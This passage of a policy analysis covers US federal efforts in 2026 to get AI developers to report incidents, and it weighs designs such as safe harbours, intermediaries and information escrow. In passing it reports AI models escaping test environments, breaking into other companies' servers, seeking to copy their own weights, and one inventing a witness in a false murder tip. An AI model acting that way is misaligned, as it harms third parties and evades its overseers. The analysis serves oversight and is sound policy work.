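President Trump named four officials to lead the task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon is a vice chair. The others are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

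At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to settle how the government should handle advanced AI, according to Stan. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and assigned Michael to build the reporting system, which should warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) adds that they set up three subcommittees, one to work with companies that run critical infrastructure, one to handle incident reporting and response, and one to deal with law enforcement.

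Who leads the process matters to a company that fears what a government might do with technical details. The head of US intelligence chairs the body that wants the reports, and Michael, a defence official, is designing the process. The 2015 information-sharing act's ban on a Defense Department channel does not stop him from designing a process for AI incidents, but developers probably could not count on the act's liability protection if the reports go to the Pentagon.

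In September, Trump signed a separate accord with AI companies. It endorses outside auditors and precautions against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by models, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, and Clayton has said that others could join. The accord is nonbinding, so a company that broke it could anger the president but could not be sued for breach.

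### What legal force each step has

| Step | What it is | Who must obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Accord, September | A nonbinding pledge | Nobody |
| Demand for immediate reports, 9 October | A public statement that cites no statute | Nobody, unless another law already requires the report |
| Federal practices, 16 October | Voluntary guidance | Nobody, unless a state adopts them |
| Advice on liability, 12 November | A recommendation to federal agencies | Nobody, since agencies may decline it |
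| Compliance guidance, 3 December | The attorney general's instructions to prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |

A president can organise advisers and direct federal agencies, but needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to give orders to private companies. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Trump could try to use the same law to require incident reports, but the next president could revoke that requirement just as quickly.

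### The practices of 16 October

The day after Michael got his assignment, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test models.

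NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump ordered agencies in September to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The agencies define a control incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises explicit or implicit limits set by the operator.

The word "implicit" covers cases that a developer could otherwise claim it didn't have to report. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent a false murder tip had not ruled out submitting forms, so the model broke no explicit rule on forms. It probably broke an implicit one, since no operator would want a test model to invent a witness. But an implicit limit depends only on what the operator would have wanted, so a company and a suspicious official can disagree about whether there was one. They can also disagree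 about what counts as "significant", since the term has no numerical threshold.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the commands as the primary cause of a control incident, though the event may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A developer may need days to work out whether anyone planted instructions, and until then it will not know which kind of incident it has. This is awkward if officials expect an immediate report.

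Much of the document is about prevention. It advises developers to restrict an agent's internet access to an approved list of sites where possible, look for hidden channels through which agents could communicate or copy a model's weights, and build ways to stop an agent quickly. It also advises them to run drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would help when a victim notices an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, but it would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the police did not know that an AI model had written to them.

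After an incident, the agencies want the developer to collect, retain and analyse the evidence. They list coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly as three separate practices, so a blog post does not replace a warning to the victim. None of the ten practices is devoted to employees who bypass their managers to report an incident.

The task force's leaders called reporting "not optional". One week later, the agencies listed notifying the government as a voluntary practice. A developer's lawyer would conclude that the company has no general legal duty to report but may annoy powerful people if it doesn't.

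Voluntary guidance also can't give a reporter the protection that pilots have under the FAA's regulation. It can't stop another regulator from using a developer's notice or a court from ordering the developer to hand over its copy.

The agencies left some of the harder work for later, including severity scores for incidents, though some of their practices may depend on severity. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, also lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

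Severity scores will matter if companies take the request for reports literally. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. If 2,000 occurred from June through August, a federal office would have received about 22 reports a day, not counting near misses. Without published scores, nobody outside the office could tell whether officials sorted the reports by danger or by which company sent them.

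### From threats to leniency

Within days of the September accord, the Federal Trade Commission threatened AI companies with legal action over unsafe products. The task force then warned that it would not tolerate late notification. The commission's threat had a stronger legal basis, because Congress has given the commission power to sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

On 12 November the task force changed its approach. At a private White House meeting, its officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. They said existing standards for punishing companies after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Eastland learned this from an administration official who asked not to be named.

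Because fines can deter reports, a government that wants to learn about escapes has reason to give up some fines. The change also suggests that officials had noticed the weakness of their October demand, which gave companies reason to fear reporting late but no reason to expect good treatment if they reported early.

Accounts differ on who would receive leniency. According to Eastland, officials wanted to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. Reuters, as EconoTimes summarises it, described a discussion about banks, energy companies and emergency services disclosing AI-powered attacks on themselves without fear of legal consequences. The task force may have discussed both. Forgiving a bank that an AI agent attacked is much easier to defend in public than forgiving the company whose agent attacked it. Reuters described possible approaches, not an adopted rule, so a developer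 would be unwise to rely on leniency yet.

### What the November advice can bind

Even if every federal agency followed the advice, it would apply only to federal enforcement decisions. State attorneys general, customers who sue for negligence, and the judges who hear those cases have no duty to follow it. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach four days after the meeting.

The advice also leaves later federal officials free to act. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek civil penalties or bring most criminal charges. Suppose a developer has an incident on 1 December 2026 and reports it that day. If the leniency ends on 12 November 2027, regulators could still seek a penalty over it for about four more years, nearly three of them under the next president.

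How much the leniency is worth depends on what "the next 12 months" means. It could be an amnesty, under which agencies never punish an incident that a company reports during the year, or a pause, after which they may punish it. In the reporting model's worked example, a company faces 8 million in ordinary liability if it reports, and it tolerates a 10% chance of political use. If federal regulators account for 3 million of that liability, an amnesty would remove all 3 million and raise the tolerable chance to 15%. A pause might remove only 1 million, because regulators could wait, and would raise the tolerable chance to about 11.7%. A company that puts the risk of political use at 12% would therefore report only under the amnesty.

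Leniency would also work less well if agencies gave it to everyone. A safe harbour rewards companies for reporting, whereas a general easing of enforcement also protects a company whose hidden incident comes out by accident. If the amnesty in the example saved a silent company the same 3 million when its incident was discovered, the tolerable chance would be 13.5% instead of 15%.

The president's control over the agencies makes the advice easier to carry out. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June that he can fire the Federal Trade Commission's members at will, he has been able to remove commissioners who ignore the advice. But the same power would let him withdraw the leniency, or make an exception for one company, without asking Congress. Whether his control makes the promise stronger or weaker for a developer would depend on whether the developer trusts Trump or fears him.

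### The Justice Department on self-reporting

On 3 December Attorney General Todd Blanche sent prosecutors guidance on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting lawbreaking, and prosecutors consider its quality when they decide whether to charge the company. The Department of Justice (2026) issued the guidance with its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which is separate from the similarly named White House task force.

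In a short passage on self-reporting, Blanche tells prosecutors that detecting a problem in time to fix and report it "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Prosecutors "may" also credit a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct. Under the FAA's stated policy, a pilot who meets its four conditions escapes the penalty, whereas a company that reports to prosecutors gets only an argument in its favour, which they may reject. The guidance supplements the Justice Manual, the department's internal rulebook, which creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court.

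Blanche also states that unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. This should reassure a developer whose model breaks into another company without instructions, because prosecutors would still need to show that responsible people had the state of mind the offence requires, such as knowing participation. For some offences, deliberately avoiding the truth is enough, so the statement offers less reassurance to a developer that dismissed its own staff's warnings about a dangerous test.

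The guidance deals with more than criminal law. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that a footnote in the guidance cites the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, recover money from companies that cheated on government contracts. A developer that had assured an agency its models were under control might worry that an incident report would look like evidence that the assurance was false.

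Records are the guidance's other main subject. Prosecutors should ask whether a company can reconstruct what people told an AI system to do and what the system then did, and whether choosing "zero data retention" was reasonable. Under that arrangement, the model's provider generally keeps no copy of prompts and outputs. Good records help a developer prove when it discovered an incident, which was the weak point in Anthropic's timeline. But a hostile official or committee can't subpoena deleted records, so the guidance discourages one of the few defences a company can use without anyone's permission. Some customers also choose zero retention to protect their own users' privacy, and it isn't clear how prosecutors will treat that reason.

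Blanche says the guidance creates no new legal obligations and the department will not become a "general regulator" of AI. Yet he describes the nonbinding accord as informative, so prosecutors could measure a company against promises that had no legal force when it made them, or that it never made. A plaintiff could similarly cite the October practices as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, so voluntary standards can gain legal weight without a vote in Congress.

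### The case for putting security officials in charge

Speed is the best argument for this arrangement. An agent that escapes a test can attack several companies within hours, and a company that finds strange activity in its logs cannot easily tell a runaway test from a foreign intelligence service. An office that receives reports from both developers and victims could match the two accounts, warn other targets and stop the government from blaming a foreign state for an American company's mistake. A state emergency office that receives a one-paragraph report within 15 days cannot do this in time.

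Security agencies also have experience protecting dangerous information. The NSA has secure systems and cleared staff for handling reports of unfixed software flaws. Few civilian regulators can read an AI agent's logs and judge whether it was trying to copy its own weights. The October practices are some evidence of expertise, since they cover hidden communication between agents and the risk of relying only on AI to supervise AI.

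The argument for secrecy was weakened when the task force's leaders commented publicly on Anthropic's report the day they received it, though Anthropic was publishing its own account anyway. Secure computers can protect a report from theft, but they can't stop officials who are entitled to read it from discussing it publicly.

An agency can also have expertise without having power over the reporter, as NASA does in aviation. The NSA or CISA could analyse AI incidents while legally barred from passing the reports to anyone who awards contracts or imposes sanctions. The case for involving security experts is therefore stronger than the case for keeping the present leadership.

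### Power to punish, and limits on use

The task force cannot fine companies, but officials connected to it can punish them in other ways. Michael works for the department that tried to blacklist Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, attended the November meeting. The same leaders run the subcommittees on law enforcement and incident reporting. By the standard of the aviation system, the task force is far too close to officials with the power to punish to be the recipient of incident reports.

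No statute written for AI incidents limits what the task force may do with a report. The 2015 act would cover little of an AI incident report, even if Congress extends it beyond 11 December. For the rest, a company depends on general secrecy laws and the restraint of whoever is in office.

The federal promises are also short-lived. The liability advice covers a year, the task force's charter gives it until February, and the Justice Department may revise its guidance as the technology changes. A statute could outlast all of them. Frequent revision has some value while nobody knows what a good AI incident report looks like, but a company has to decide now whether to give the government a document it may keep for decades.

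### Whether companies get equal treatment

The practices and the compliance guidance apply to every company on paper, but critics doubt that officials will apply them equally. The day after Blanche issued his guidance, Weissmann, a former federal prosecutor and frequent critic of Trump, accused the department of not applying it to Nvidia. In November the chipmaker had ousted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, according to Eastland, who adds that Huang was close to the president. Weissmann argued that the department had no known investigation of Nvidia, although the company had never had a chief compliance officer. Blanche had said he had no reason to think Nvidia was anything but a "good corporate citizen".

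The accusation is weak evidence of favouritism so far. The guidance was one day old, and it covers how prosecutors should assess a company they are already investigating, not whom they should investigate. Prosecutors also often keep investigations secret. But Weissmann has identified a gap in the guidance, because a department could apply the same test to every company it investigates and still favour its friends by never investigating them.

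The task force could reduce this suspicion by publishing, for each kind of incident, how many reports it received, how quickly it replied and how many it referred for enforcement. There are so few developers, however, that readers might guess which company each referral involved. An inspector general or a bipartisan group of legislators could instead compare the cases confidentially, though a president can dismiss an inspector general, as Trump did Michael Atkinson.

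Meanwhile the process depends on goodwill. On 30 November, according to Fischer and Presta, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

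## Which designs hold up under which kind of distrust

The federal process relies on goodwill between developers and officials. Other designs would need less goodwill, but a design that reassures a frightened company can fail to reassure a suspicious official, or can make the public more suspicious of both.

### What the cases have in common

In the earlier cases, people kept reporting when the recipient could not hurt them, as with pilots, or when the law required it, as with banks. Protections that depended on repeated agreement were fragile. The airline programmes and the 2015 information-sharing act both lapsed even though nearly everyone involved wanted to keep them.

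The cases differ most in who reports and on whom. Pilots are numerous and hard to identify, and banks report on their customers. Frontier AI developers are few, report on themselves, and are often the only ones who know about a near miss. None of the cases has all these features, so none is a complete model.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They treat who receives reports, whether reporters are anonymous and how reporting is enforced as separate parts of a system. Legislators can therefore combine designs. Nobody has tested the designs against one another, so the ratings below are judgements.

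| Design | Company fears officials | Officials suspect company | Public suspects both | Governments suspect one another | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | Helps a lot if the president does not control it | Little effect | Little effect | Helps a little | Enforcement |
| Use limit and safe harbour | Helps while the law lasts | Little effect | Can make it worse | Helps if it binds all of them | Some accountability |
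| Objective trigger | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps a little | Helps a lot | New kinds of incident |
| Several recipients | Can make it worse | Helps a little | Helps if the recipients are rivals | Helps a lot | Confidentiality |
| Independent investigation | Depends on who appoints the investigator | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | Helps a little | Speed and secrecy |
| De-identified public summaries | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a little | Detail |
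| Information escrow | Helps a lot | Helps a little | Little effect | Helps if they share control | Speed |

### An intermediary

NASA's role in aviation incident reporting is the best evidence that sending reports through an intermediary makes them less likely to be used politically. But a federal intermediary for AI would answer to the same president as the agencies that a company fears.

A recipient outside the executive branch would avoid that problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes professional associations among the possible recipients, and a House bill, H.R. 9333, would allow a university. Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Republican Jeff Hurd and fellow Democrat Don Beyer (Office of Rep. Ross, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*). Under Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026),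 NIST would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI "flaws", and a university or research institution could keep the national database. A flaw need not have caused harm, so the programme could collect much of the information that near misses reveal. For incidents themselves, NIST would only bring people together to consider a process. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) earlier proposed a voluntary national hub for incidents, probably also at NIST.

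The substitute text gives reporters no legal protection, such as a use limit, a safe harbour or an exemption from public-records laws. A university could not fine a developer, but a plaintiff could still demand the developer's report.

A university would also be vulnerable to a president who wanted to weaken the system, since NIST could end its agreement or Congress could cut its funding. A fee on developers, fixed by statute, would make this harder. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, already includes a fee to cover the cost of registering large developers. If an intermediary cost $10 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million. They could afford this, since the bill counts a developer as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three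 years. Collecting five years' fees in advance would fund the intermediary past the next presidential election. Critics might say the industry had bought its own watchdog, which is a reason to give the companies no say in how the intermediary spends the money.

### Use limits and safe harbours

Aviation's rules show that use limits, which lower political risk, and safe harbours, which lower liability, can last for decades. Their weak points are expiry dates and exceptions.

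The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would give developers who report incidents the strongest protection of any current federal proposal. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a reportable event. Nobody could obtain the report through discovery or use it in a case against the developer that sent it. Federal, state and local governments could not use it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. The same limits would apply if Commerce shared the report with another agency.

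But Moran's bill would still let agencies use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. This exception is sensible when a model is attacking other companies, but it is also the greatest risk to a company such as Anthropic. The Pentagon cited national security when it blacklisted Anthropic, and an official who wanted to do so again could argue that the exception applied. The bill would therefore protect a developer better from fines than from blacklisting.

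Congress could narrow the exception by listing the permitted uses, such as warning other targets and stopping an attack in progress, and by barring the government from using a report to justify procurement bans, export controls or action on employees' visas. The government would then need independent evidence to restrict the export of a model that really was too dangerous to export. This is a serious drawback, because the developer's report may be the best evidence available.

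Critics object that safe harbours protect negligent companies. In the reporting model's worked example, a reported incident costs the company 9 million before any political loss. Suppose a precaution costs 3 million and cuts the chance of an incident from 50% to 10%. It saves the company 3.6 million on average, so it is worth buying. If a safe harbour halves the company's liability, a reported incident costs 5 million and the precaution saves only 2 million on average. A company that considers only its own costs will then skip the precaution.

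Lawmakers can reduce this effect by attaching conditions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs protection for participants with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and opposes a blanket safe harbour for severe harms, arguing that liability is what gives a developer's other duties consequences. A statute could waive government fines but leave victims free to sue. It could also withhold the waiver from a developer that had skipped basic precautions. In the example, this would make the precaution worth buying again.

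Somebody then has to decide what counts as basic. If that person is an official the company distrusts, the condition brings back the fear that the safe harbour was meant to remove. A short published checklist would leave less to opinion. One item might be whether the developer had restricted the model's internet access to an approved list of sites.

Fear of lawsuits also stops companies from pooling what they know, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. He writes that after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed to a shared system in the way he hoped. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other developers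 would learn nothing from it, and a suspicious public would probably call it a cover-up.

### Objective triggers

An objective reporting trigger, such as a model accessing someone else's computer without authorisation, makes the penalty for concealment more predictable and makes it harder for officials to act on political motives. The breach-notification laws and the dispute over California's vaguer wording both support this design. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty partly explains OpenAI's gaps in reporting to the EU. If so, a clearer trigger could bring in more reports even from companies that have no political fears.

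The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses the four categories in the state laws but no longer requires injury for two of them. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and its category for deceptive models keeps the disputed phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk".

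Moran's bill would also cover near misses. A developer would have to report an incident if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, such as a third party's action, prevented it. This test separates safeguards that worked from those that failed without consequences, which is what engineers most need to know. But it requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and a company and a hostile official could disagree about that.

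McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents. Officials have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and he thinks the politics are easier because there is wide agreement that such reports serve both companies and the public. Product harms are more contentious because they lead to lawsuits. Reporting limited to security incidents would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare's portal. It would probably have missed the false murder tip, because the model only filled in a form open to anyone.

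Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime because the year's testing failures came from faulty test environments, and long-standing cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. He does not know whether the companies' warnings about their models are true, and notes that nobody can prove or refute such warnings beforehand. But even an official who regards every warning as lobbying can confirm a break-in from a log on somebody else's server. If Thallam's diagnosis is right, though, companies face more liability for admitting to these failures, because a failure that old standards would have prevented looks like negligence.

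Moran's bill would let the commerce secretary add incident categories through rulemaking, to catch new kinds of incident that a narrow trigger would miss. Rulemaking takes longer than a decision about one company, but a rule applies to every developer, so it is poorly suited to punishing a single one.

### Several recipients at once

The 2019 Ukraine complaint supports sending a report to several recipients, because the report is then harder to suppress, but each recipient adds a risk that someone will use it politically.

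Under the July FRONTIER text, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the Commerce Department. Suppose 20 of them did, and each of the 21 recipients, including Commerce, had an independent 1% chance of misusing a given report. The chance of at least one misusing it would be about 19% (1 − 0.99²¹), nearly twice what the company in the worked example will tolerate. A remedy based on the EU's rule on software flaws could give one recipient the full account and the rest only the date and kind of incident, which is enough for them to see if Commerce does nothing.

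A state attorney general who opted in could also sue a developer that failed to report. The penalty is up to $1 million a day, so hiding an incident for 30 days could cost $30 million, enough to double the political risk that the company in the worked example will tolerate. But the US attorney general could halt a state's case by filing a federal one over the same violations. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a friendly company could file a weak case and settle it for a small sum.

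Moran's bill would require the commerce secretary to tell Congress within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The secretary would inform the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. If one party controlled both chambers, eight of these ten people would belong to it. Adding the senior minority member of each committee would give each party eight, but six more people could then leak the information.

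The most contested part of the FRONTIER Act is whether states may keep their own reporting laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the July version would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill's longer forerunner the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Incident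 reports would therefore still go to several recipients, and a company may fear the extra exposure.

### Independent investigation

An independent investigation mainly changes what people believe after a report. It also makes discovery more likely, as METR and Redwood's findings about the Hugging Face breach show. But a company that sets the investigation's scope can keep investigators away from the worst facts.

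GovAI, a research institute, wants the law to require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It is hard to decide whom the investigators should be independent of. The July FRONTIER text would have the largest developers hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. These verifiers would assess a company's safety arrangements at least every six months, which is not the same as investigating each incident. Officials may distrust the verifiers because the company pays them, and the company may distrust them because their licences depend on an under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints. The bill would have the head of the Government Accountability Office report each year on the verifiers' independence from the industry, but not from the administration.

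The Institute for Security and Technology observes that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. That independence would be from the companies, and a company that distrusts the government would object to it most. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see near misses for themselves. If they raised the chance of discovery in the worked example from 30% to 60%, the tolerable chance of political use would rise from 10% to 35%, but a hostile administration would then have its own staff inside the companies.

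Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also raise the stakes of disclosure by requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator needs to know about earlier incidents to decide well. But a developer would know that an honest report could lead the regulator to block a product launch, and would fear this more if it thought the regulator favoured a competitor.

A board with members from both parties can deadlock. The Federal Election Commission has six seats, no more than three of which may go to one party, and it needs four votes to act. Tied votes have often stopped it from investigating, and in spring 2025 it lost so many members that it could not act. A president may also be able to take control of a board by dismissing members from the other party, now that the Supreme Court has weakened the protections against removal.

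The first danger would be smaller if staff had to open an investigation whenever an objective trigger was met and the board could only vote to stop it, because a tied vote would leave the investigation running. To reduce the second, Congress could place the investigators in the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The president cannot dismiss the office's head, who serves a single 15-year term. The Constitution would not let such a body punish anyone, but investigators do not need that power to establish facts. Congress could still cut the office's budget or pressure it, so the risk would come from the majority party in Congress instead of the president.

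### Public summaries on a fixed timetable

Regular anonymized summaries give the public some information to judge by when the reports themselves are secret. They barely change the consequences a company faces for filing a report, though they can show the company whether officials treat others fairly. A fixed publication date matters because an official who chooses when to publish could release embarrassing figures just before an election. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require a yearly summary for Congress and the president from January 2028.

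People easily misread raw counts, as the aviation and vaccine figures show, and small counts can also delay publication. Suppose an office publishes a category of incident only if at least three of five developers contributed to it, so that readers cannot easily tell whose incident it was. If each developer has a 30% chance of such an incident in any quarter, the office could publish the category in only 16% of quarters. Over a full year, each developer's chance rises to 76%, and the office could publish in 91% of years. Yearly summaries would therefore be much more complete, but a developer could wait many months to learn of a fault it shares with others, so urgent warnings need a separate channel.

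Confidentiality can deepen public suspicion, especially among people who already think that companies and the government protect each other. They could reasonably take limits on the use of reports as proof of a bargain between the two. The best response is to keep only necessary secrets and to publish figures on how the office handles reports and how many faults developers have fixed. Confirmation by an auditor from outside the administration would make those figures harder to dismiss, though they still wouldn't persuade people who distrust every auditor.

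### Information escrow

In an information escrow, a person gives sensitive information to a trusted agent, who releases it only if conditions set in advance are met. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, developed the idea mainly for sexual harassment, where victims are often afraid to be the first to accuse someone. Their version works as follows:

1. A victim deposits an allegation with the agent and sets a condition, such as two further allegations against the same person.
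2. The agent keeps the allegation confidential and does nothing with it.
3. Other victims may deposit their own allegations, without knowing whether anyone came before them.
4. When the third allegation arrives, the agent sends all three to the authorities.
5. Until then, any victim remains free to complain directly.

The agent has little or no discretion, so depositors need only trust it to follow instructions. Because nobody can see the earlier deposits, similar accounts corroborate each other better than accusations that follow a news story. The drawbacks are delay and what Ayres and Unkovic call orphaned deposits, which stay in escrow because no matching deposit ever arrives. Some people who would have complained openly may also use the escrow instead. The article was theoretical, since nobody had yet put an allegation escrow into practice. Ayres and Unkovic concluded that escrow is most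 useful when people under-report true complaints and more than one person is likely to know of the wrongdoing.

AI developers could use the same scheme for faults that they may share. The first company to admit that its models escape from tests takes all the criticism, even if its competitors have the same problem. Suppose that company deposits a report, and each of four competitors independently has a 20% chance of depositing a report of the same fault. There is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one does, in which case the companies with matching reports would come forward together. In the other 41% of cases, the first company's report would stay sealed unless it had an expiry date.

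#### A report that two parties must agree to open

The release condition can also be political. Suppose a developer finds on 3 March that a model under test has entered the servers of two other companies through an unknown software flaw.

1. The developer immediately warns both companies and the maker of the software. These warnings do not go into escrow.
2. It encrypts its full report, including the logs and what its staff knew, and deposits the file. The agent records the time and a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file, and gives the developer a receipt.
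3. The agent tells two officials, a Republican and a Democrat, that the developer has deposited a report about an escape from a test.
4. Each official holds half of the decryption key, and neither half works alone.
5. If both agree that other companies are still in danger, they open the report and may use it only to deal with that danger.

Suppose the company in the worked example thinks there is a 12% chance that one of the officials would want to open its report for political reasons. If that official could open it alone, the company would stay silent, because it tolerates only a 10% risk. If both officials must agree, and the other would go along with a political opening one time in four, the risk falls to 3% and the company deposits the report.

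The second key also keeps some reports sealed that should be opened. If the danger is real and each official has an independent 80% chance of recognising it, both will recognise it only 64% of the time, so 36% of these reports would stay sealed. That share would be higher if one official's party were close to the company, since that official might refuse whatever the evidence.

A tie-breaker would help. Suppose a retired judge decides whenever the officials disagree, and rules correctly 90% of the time. The officials would then open about 93% of the reports that need opening, up from 64%, while the risk of opening one for political reasons would rise only from 3% to about 4%. Both parties would have to accept the judge before any dispute begins, because agreeing on one afterwards would be much harder.

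Delay is a problem even when everyone acts in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, stresses timely notice to the people who can act on it. If a runaway agent can break into one more company each day, two weeks of argument among the officials could allow 14 more break-ins. The warnings in the first step must therefore stay outside the escrow, and the officials need a deadline measured in hours during an ongoing attack.

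Even if nobody ever opens the report, the receipt proves that the developer had written it by 3 March and has not changed it since. Anthropic could have used such a receipt in October to support its account of when it discovered the visa applications, though a receipt cannot show that a company did not know earlier. Escrow would not stop a court or a congressional committee from demanding the developer's own copy, and a deposit would not satisfy California's reporting law unless the state agreed to accept it.

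Ayres and Unkovic also describe a harsher form of escrow, from an addiction clinic in Denver that the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about in 1971. A patient could leave a letter confessing to cocaine use, and the clinic would mail it if a random test showed that the patient had used cocaine again. An AI developer could similarly promise to repair its test environment within 60 days and let the escrow agent release the developer's report if an auditor found that the repair had not been made. Officials who suspect the developer of empty promises would then have a reason to wait.

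### Where the current proposals fit

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigation of serious cases;
4. make it easier to establish whose AI agent was responsible;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours for candid, early reports;
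7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these would help an official or a member of the public who suspects the company. More reliable attribution, for instance, would make it easier to trace a victim's logs to the developer, making it riskier for the company to stay silent. Only the safe harbour would directly reduce what a company loses by reporting. If Congress adopted only the other six, a developer that feared the administration would have to give it more information without getting any more protection. Testing the safe harbour first is reasonable, since nobody knows how many more reports it would bring, but companies wouldn't know whether the protection would continue after a temporary trial.

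The three federal bills also have different strengths. Moran's bill has the best limit on how officials can use the reports, but the commerce secretary would decide which developers it covers, receive their reports and impose penalties of up to $2 million a day. The July FRONTIER text has clearer reporting triggers and more recipients. It tells the under secretary to restrict access to the reports, but its reporting section does not stop officials from using them against the developer. H.R. 9333 allows the most independent recipient, a university, but does not protect anyone who reports to it. A bill could combine Moran's use limit, FRONTIER's triggers and a university recipient, since nothing in the three texts makes those parts incompatible.

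Congress has written AI bills quickly but has been slow to pass them. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts seven weeks from the discussion draft of FRONTIER's forerunner to the bill's introduction. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.
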